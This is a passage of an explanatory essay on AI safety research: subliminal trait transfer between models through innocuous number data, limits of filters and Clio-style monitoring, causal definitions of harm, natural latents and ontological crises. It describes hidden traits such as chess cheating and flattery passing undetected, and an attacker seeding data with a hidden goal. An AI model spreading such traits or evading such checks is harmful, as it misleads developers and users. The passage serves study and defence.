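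Tests on small networks suggest that the effect often survives those steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) used networks with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three meaningless ones. The teacher learned to read digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs, but it could then read digits with 55 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives about 10. Its training steps pointed very slightly towards better digit reading, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would be the same direction and 0 a right angle). When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student copied the meaningless outputs as well as before.

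However, a shared start is not always enough. Zhang and Chen took a network that recognised both digits and clothing, trained it to confuse trousers with sandals, and then had a student copy only its answers about digits. In a small ordinary network, the student made the mistake about 41 per cent as often as its teacher. In a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the student hardly made the mistake. There, the change that caused the confusion barely affected the teacher's answers about digits.

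### What the filter merges

The owl-loving teacher's lists must differ from the neutral teacher's in some way, or students could not learn different things from them. But a filter that checks only meaning describes every list the same way, as a row of numbers with nothing suggestive in it. Because the filter merges the lists, forbidding more numbers would not help.

Cloud and colleagues also tried language models as more capable judges of the data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that neither these judges nor the other methods could identify the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, so the signal depends on more than which numbers appear.

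Even a perfect description of the data would not settle whether it is dangerous. The two-weight example shows this, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) show it with real models in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained copies of one model on the same 25,800 number sequences, generated by a cat-loving teacher model. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when they adjusted all its weights, and 87 per cent of the time when they used the smallest version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the weights. An auditor who tested the dataset on the first student would have passed it as safe for the second.

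### Replications and disputes

The effect also occurs without LoRA, although for a few months in 2026 it looked as though it might be a quirk of that method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in Qwen and Gemma models, but found that it was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that medium-sized add-ons had done best because the same learning rate was used for every size. When the rate was tuned for each size, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait best. Training all the weights also transferred it strongly with 500,000 examples.

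Nief and colleagues also found a limit to the danger. One of their students said "wolf" in 50 per cent of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 per cent without a system prompt, not far above the untrained model's 9. They also found no transfer in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe, with a different set-up, got students based on Llama 3.1 8B to name the teacher's animal almost every time. A negative result with one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model is immune.

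A love of owls is a very simple trait, which the version of the study published in *Nature* lists as a limitation. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex traits.

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters with 95.2% accuracy | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% accuracy | 27.3% before training |
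| Answers in French if the prompt has a female name | Number sequences | French for 23.5% of prompts with female names | 0% for male names |
| Cheats at chess against a computer | Number sequences | Tries to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% for the untrained model |

The students always fell short of their teachers, and some results needed more than the text the teachers wrote. The chess student, for instance, learned from both the numbers its teacher wrote and the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Students learned part of a fourth skill, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, when trained on such probabilities, but learned only the answer format from text alone.

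Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposed that some tokens are entangled, so making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write "087". But other researchers found that transfer continued after they removed the entangled tokens.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the instruction to love an animal acts like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar one. Cancelling the vector in the teacher removed nearly all the transfer. This would explain why the trait does not pass to other models, since each represents "owl" in its own direction. Hadley and Gultepe looked for the same vector in their students and found it only when they had steered the teacher with a vector. When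 they had given the teacher an instruction instead, its students acquired the trait without the vector. They also found that adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared made transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, which suggests that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal.

### One harm needs a test, the other needs a history

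Adding a test category is enough to detect flattery, because all the evidence is in the model's answers. For subliminal learning, testing the student model helps only if the tester thinks of the trait and uses a prompt that reveals it. A tester who never used a female name would see no French from Dubiński's student. Many of Feng's students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

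The missing information is where the data came from. In the *Nature* paper, Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine "not just behavior, but the origins of models and training data". A useful record would include which model wrote the data, that model's base model, the tests it had passed, and how the student will train. Two files of numbers that look identical would then have different descriptions, and a developer could refuse the one from a misaligned copy of the student.

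Keeping such a record takes more work than adding a test category. Developers often train new models on the output of their own older ones, so refusing all data from related models would be expensive. The record can also miss harms because it depends on which tests the teacher was given. A teacher that flatters users would have a clean record if nobody had tested it for flattery. Data from the open web may have no reliable record at all. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that an attacker could give a model a hidden goal and publish useful training data written by that model for others with the same base model to use.

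Another option is to describe the data by its effect on the model about to learn from it. Hadley and Gultepe ran number lists from steered teachers through the original model and calculated how training on them would change it. The average change correlated with the teacher's steering vector, although nobody could see any sign of the trait in the lists. The result is promising, but they already knew which vectors to compare the change with, and a developer looking for an unknown trait would not have that information.

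### Looking for harms that nobody listed

GPT-4o's testers noticed that something was wrong without having a category for it, which is a point in favour of open-ended review. People can't read millions of conversations, though. Anthropic built a system, Clio, to summarise how people use its Claude models without a list of topics fixed in advance. *Clio* (2024) and an outside study of its privacy, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), describe how it works:

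1. A language model writes short descriptions of each conversation, called facets, such as its topic or the task the user set. It leaves out personal details.
2. Clio turns one facet into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together, and sorts the conversations into clusters.
3. A language model summarises each cluster, and Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or users.
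4. Another check looks for private information in the summaries.
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad groups such as "Writing assistance" to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy. Analysts explore them on a map, which they can colour by other facets, such as language.

A system like this can find an unexpected kind of use if it is common enough. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. If a harm occurs once in 50,000 conversations, a sample of a million contains about 20 cases, and Clio would drop them even if it had grouped them perfectly. Lowering the minimum would weaken the protection it gives users' privacy.

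Flattery was probably common enough to pass, but grouping by topic would have hidden it. A conversation in which the model praises a terrible business plan would be grouped with one in which it points out the flaws, because both are about business plans. To separate them, the analyst would need a facet that describes how the model responded to the user's ideas, and would need some suspicion of what might be wrong to choose that facet. A broader facet, such as the tone of the answers, would need less foresight, and OpenAI's testers had been worried about tone.

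Clio would do no better than a filter at detecting the trait in the number lists. The teacher that loved owls and the teacher with no favourite animal were both given the task of continuing a sequence of numbers, so Clio would put their lists in the same cluster. The trait might show up later in conversations with the student, if it appeared often enough and one of Clio's facets recorded it.

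## Whether harm can be defined without choosing an abstraction

An analyst using Clio has to choose its facets, and people also chose the descriptions that the earlier methods use. A correct definition of harm might make such choices unnecessary. If people could apply it directly to what happened, any description that gave a different answer would be mistaken. Several researchers have written definitions precise enough to test whether this is possible.

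### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by asking how much better off a person would have been if the agent had acted differently. To answer this, they use a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each that gives its value from its causes. The harm of an action a that led to outcome y is

harm(a, y) = Σ P(y* under ā | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

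Here ā is a default action, U is the person's utility, and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have had. Outcomes that would have been no better for the person count as zero.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both treatments have an 80 per cent survival rate, so survival statistics don't distinguish them. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, while treatment 2 kills such patients in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent of cases.

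That result takes "no treatment" as the default. The table gives the expected harm under each possible default, with survival worth 1 and death 0, assuming the course of the disease and the reactions to the two drugs are independent.

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
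| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Changing the default from no treatment to treatment 2 reverses the ranking of the two treatments. A doctor who subtracts expected harm from expected utility would choose treatment 1 if the default is no treatment (0.8 against 0.7) and treatment 2 if the default is treatment 2 (0.8 against 0.64).

Richens and colleagues let the user choose the default action, just as the designers of a drug trial choose its comparison group. If a doctor neglects to give the standard treatment, the sensible default is giving it, while for a passer-by with no duty of care it is doing nothing.

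The user may also have to choose which causal paths count. In one story from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead to stop Eve from torturing him to death. The two stories have the same equations, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues get this result by measuring the direct harm of the theft, which ignores its effect on Eve, but the total harm of the shooting. They conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until someone specifies the kind of harm. For them, a definition succeeds if it gives an exact answer once the user has supplied the model, the utility, the default and the paths.

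### Harm compared with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility d, the level of well-being a person could reasonably expect. An event X = x that led to outcome o harms someone if

1. u(o) < d, so the outcome is worse than the default; and
2. there is an alternative x′ such that X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

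The harm is strict if, in addition, the person would have been no worse off under x′. In this definition, one tests whether x was a cause by changing it to x′, and may hold other variables at their actual values.

In their example, a driverless car approaches a stationary car on a motorway and will hit it within 8 seconds. Bob, the driver, officially needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob far less than a collision would have. Let the utility be 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he is injured at the fence and 0 if the cars collide, with a default of 1.

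Suppose the model allows two actions, steering into the fence and doing nothing. Bob's injury is worse than the default, and if we hold fixed that no collision happened, doing nothing would have left him unhurt, so the car harmed him. The harm isn't strict, because in reality doing nothing would have led to the collision. The manufacturer can therefore argue that steering into the fence was justified.

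Bob claims that, with a warning, he could have swerved around the stationary car. To represent this, the model needs a third action, alerting the driver. If Bob is right about his driving, the harm becomes strict. Adding one value to one variable changes the verdict, although the car did the same thing in both models. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, but they consider their definition successful because it shows exactly what the two sides disagree about.

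The default utility can also change whether an outcome counts as harm. A waiter who gets no tip falls below the default in America, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

Each group has found counterexamples to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient, who then has a rare, terrible reaction. Under the other group's definition, the harm is zero if the standard drug is the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that the user need not choose that default. In their own counterexample, two enemy sharpshooters watch a soldier drowning in a river. One will shoot him if an officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have worked, so the officer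 harmed the soldier under Beckers and colleagues' definition, even though the soldier was certain to die.

### Two rocks and a bottle

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock separate the objective part of a causal model from the part the modeller chooses. The modeller chooses the variables, and the world then determines which equations are correct. No set of variables is uniquely correct.

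In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would otherwise have shattered the bottle a moment later.

A small model has three variables: whether Suzy throws a rock, whether Billy throws a rock and whether the bottle shatters. The bottle shatters if either throws. A larger model adds whether Suzy's rock hits and whether Billy's rock hits, where Billy's hits only if Suzy's has not. Both models give the same outcome for the bottle for every combination of throws.

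Suppose the bottle's owner has a utility of 1 if the bottle is intact and 0 if it is broken, and the default utility is 1. The table applies Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm to this case.

| Model | Did Suzy's throw harm the owner? | Did Billy's throw harm the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Three variables | Only jointly with Billy's | Only jointly with Suzy's |
| Five variables | Yes | No |

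In the small model, the bottle breaks even without Suzy's throw because Billy still throws. In the larger model, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, so the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) works through this step. We cannot do the same for Billy's throw by holding fixed that Suzy's rock did not hit, because it did.

With "don't throw" as the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives each throw a total harm of 0 in both models, since the other rock would have broken the bottle. The direct harm of Suzy's throw is 0 in the small model but 1 in the larger one, where the user can exclude the path from her throw to Billy's miss. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) likewise finds that, for causal effects in general, the level of abstraction changes how an effect divides into direct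 and indirect parts, but not the total. Total harm therefore satisfies part of the original hope, because adding intermediate variables leaves it unchanged. However, it counts neither throw as harmful, even though the owner has lost a bottle.

Splitting one outcome into several can also change whether an act counts as harm. In an example that Beckers and colleagues discuss, Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks Betty's arm. If the only outcomes are "drowned" and "saved", the rescue did no harm. If we split "saved" into "saved with a broken arm" and "saved unhurt", the rescue was harmful, provided that Veronica could have saved Betty unhurt and that this outcome is the default.

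Adding a variable to a model can change which events count as causes, even if the variable adds no information. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) compares two logically equivalent models of a doorbell, one of which has an extra variable that merely names a combination of two others. One event counts as a cause only in the model without the extra variable.

### Why some models are better than others

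If adding a variable could reverse any verdict, the definitions would be of little use in court. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows that verdicts can be this unstable by constructing an endless series of models in which the same event alternates between being a cause and not being one. Each model adds one variable without disturbing the relations among the old ones.

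The construction relies on far-fetched possibilities. If the definition ignores possibilities less normal than what happened, and each new variable departs from its equation only in abnormal cases, then adding variables can't turn a single event that isn't a cause into one. Halpern calls this a strong assumption, though often a reasonable one.

Someone then has to decide what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock list statistical regularity, moral norms, institutional policies and the proper working of organs or machines as possible standards. They cite an experiment in which participants read about a department that let assistants take pens but prohibited professors from doing so. When both took pens and a problem resulted, participants were more likely to name the professor as the cause. A definition of harm built on this notion of cause therefore contains judgments about how people should behave.

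They also offer criteria for the variables themselves:

- The model should correctly predict what happens when somebody intervenes on its variables.
- If two events compete as causes, some variable should differ according to which of them was responsible, such as which rock hit the bottle.
- Each variable needs enough values. If any push on a stuck door sets off an alarm but only a hard push opens it, the model has to separate ordinary pushes from hard ones.
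- Separate variables should not be logically linked. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" can't both be variables, since she can't do the second without the first.
- A verdict that stays the same as the modeller adds variables deserves more trust.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) adds that a proper abstraction preserves causal properties from one level of detail to another.

These criteria give a good reason to prefer the five-variable model of the bottle, which separates a case where Suzy's rock arrives first from one where both rocks arrive together. But the three-group description of the room with the vase would also meet them. It correctly predicts where each move takes the robot, its values exclude one another, and adding the vase doesn't change what it implies about how the robot reached C. The criteria test how well a model answers the questions that can be expressed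 in it, and this description can't express whether the robot harmed the vase's owner.

*Causes and Explanations*, which set out an earlier version of Halpern's definition of cause, accepts that the choice of variables depends partly on what the model is for. Halpern and Hitchcock likewise don't expect their criteria to select a single model. They would be satisfied if people could give reasons for and against a choice of variables.

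An AI applying such a definition of harm would have to use its own variables. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI's expected causal harm relative to the AI's internal model and a baseline decision. A loss that isn't represented in that model would not affect the expected harm.

### Natural latents

Perhaps the structure of the world leads people and machines to the same variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with hidden variables, called latents, and Alice's latents may be completely different from Bob's.

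A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, or P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a container. Measuring any moderately large chunk of the gas gives the temperature very precisely, so the temperature satisfies redundancy. Given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in a distant chunk, so the temperature also satisfies mediation.

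The main theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could use that satisfies mediation. Mediation requires Bob's latent to contain all the information the two parts share. Alice's latent can be determined from either part alone, so it is included in that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it.

The converse also holds for latents that satisfy mediation. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of whichever one he uses, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition.

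Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats the experiment with the same coin. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a complete guess. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most twice that uncertainty, about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from almost fair coins, whose majority is hard to predict. A small average error can therefore leave borderline cases undecided.

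The bound also worsens as the number of observables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 instead of 1,000 separate observations. Some pairs of observables have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

### From shared concepts to harm

Natural latents preserve the vase's condition better than reward-based abstraction does. Suppose the robot wanders at random around the three-place room but never takes the direct path between A and C. Ten steps later, its location is almost independent of where it started, but the vase is in the same condition. The vase's condition is therefore approximately a natural latent between the room now and the room ten steps later. The reward-based description kept only the robot's location, which is not a natural latent here.

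If nobody tidies up, however, the arrangement of the shards and every scratch on the floor persist too. The natural latent then includes all of these, and neither condition makes the broken vase more important than the scratches. Bob's model would contain enough information to work out whether the vase is broken, but Alice would still have to tell him that this matters. Natural latents therefore help with merging states, but not with weighting or labelling them. For example, the temperature of gas in a sealed tank on an uninhabited planet is as natural as the temperature of a nursery, though only the nursery's temperature affects anyone's welfare.

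People can also value things that are not natural in this sense. Suppose a patient is in pain for a minute during surgery and keeps no memory or other trace of it. The pain isn't a natural latent for the patient's state the day before and the day after, because neither state reveals it. The pain might be a natural latent for two recordings made during the operation. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide the world into observables, so their theorem depends on a prior choice of description.

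*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to expect natural concepts to differ from valued ones. It traces values to what organisms need to stay alive, and argues that organisms rely on past associations with value to decide which aspects of a situation are relevant. If this is right, a machine with no such needs could share people's concept of temperature without sharing their sense of which temperatures are dangerous.

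Wentworth and Lorell claim only that the theorem guarantees translation, and it does. A guarantee about harm would also require an argument that whatever people count as harm can be worked out from natural latents.

### Evidence that representations converge

Some evidence suggests that different minds arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the candidate meanings. Neural networks also contain features that people can interpret. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike and approach a shared model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says researchers don't agree on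 what the models are converging to.

Later work disputes how much representations converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the similarity scores for agreement that larger models can show by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), overall similarity then mostly stopped rising with model size. Models still increasingly agreed on which items are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove the trend in overall similarity because it is applied to the best-matching pair of layers. They consider the question open.

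This matters for harm because many safety methods rely on distances. Two models could both place a photograph of a broken vase near photographs of other broken vases, but at different distances from a photograph of an intact one. A penalty based on that distance would differ between the models.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. Training made language models less alike: on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. The remaining similarity was concentrated in how the models process input and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper attributes this similarity to shared architectures and data. Training data written by people would also pass on human concepts, which helps people communicate with a model but doesn't show that those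 concepts follow from the structure of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection, that agreement between models doesn't establish a single reality behind them.

### When the model of the world changes

A definition of harm that works in one model of the world may stop working when the AI adopts a better model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Defining the AI's goal entirely by its sensory inputs would avoid the crisis, since those inputs keep the same form in every model, but De Blanc rejects this because programmers care about the world outside the AI and because the AI might tamper with its inputs.

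The alternative is to translate the goal by mapping states of the new model to states of the old one. De Blanc searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make the two models agree as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give almost the same result as predicting the effect in the original model. The sensor readings should match too.

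In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best maps from ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. They split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells. The agent's goal carried over as people would expect, with a utility of 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere.

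If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third cell, the same map would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. This is a reasonable guess, but the search uses only predictions and provides no way to check the guess against what the programmers wanted. De Blanc wanted a well-defined procedure with intuitive results and regards this one as a first attempt that requires too much computation for large models.

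Natural latents offer a firmer answer for some goals, such as that of the agent that regulates temperature and then learns quantum physics. Suppose the new theory makes the same predictions as the old one about separate chunks of gas, and its variables explain why those chunks agree. The theorem then guarantees that the agent can work out the temperature from the new variables, even if none of them refers to atoms.

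A goal that refers to nothing real has no such guarantee. In a 2020 forum post, Wentworth argued that people's values depend on variables in their own models of the world, and that some of those variables may correspond to nothing outside the model. The happiness of ghosts is an example. Nothing in the world carries information about it, so it fails the redundancy condition, and a better model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to it. De Blanc's search would still return the best map available, and the agent would pursue whatever that map matched with the ghosts.

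On Wentworth's view, to succeed, an AI would have to identify what people's variables refer to and recognise when they refer to nothing. It would then need a way to decide what to protect. A family that tends a grave because they believe their grandmother's spirit rests there might stop if they lose that belief, or continue out of love for her. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values in such cases, since an AI meant to serve those values would have to do the same.
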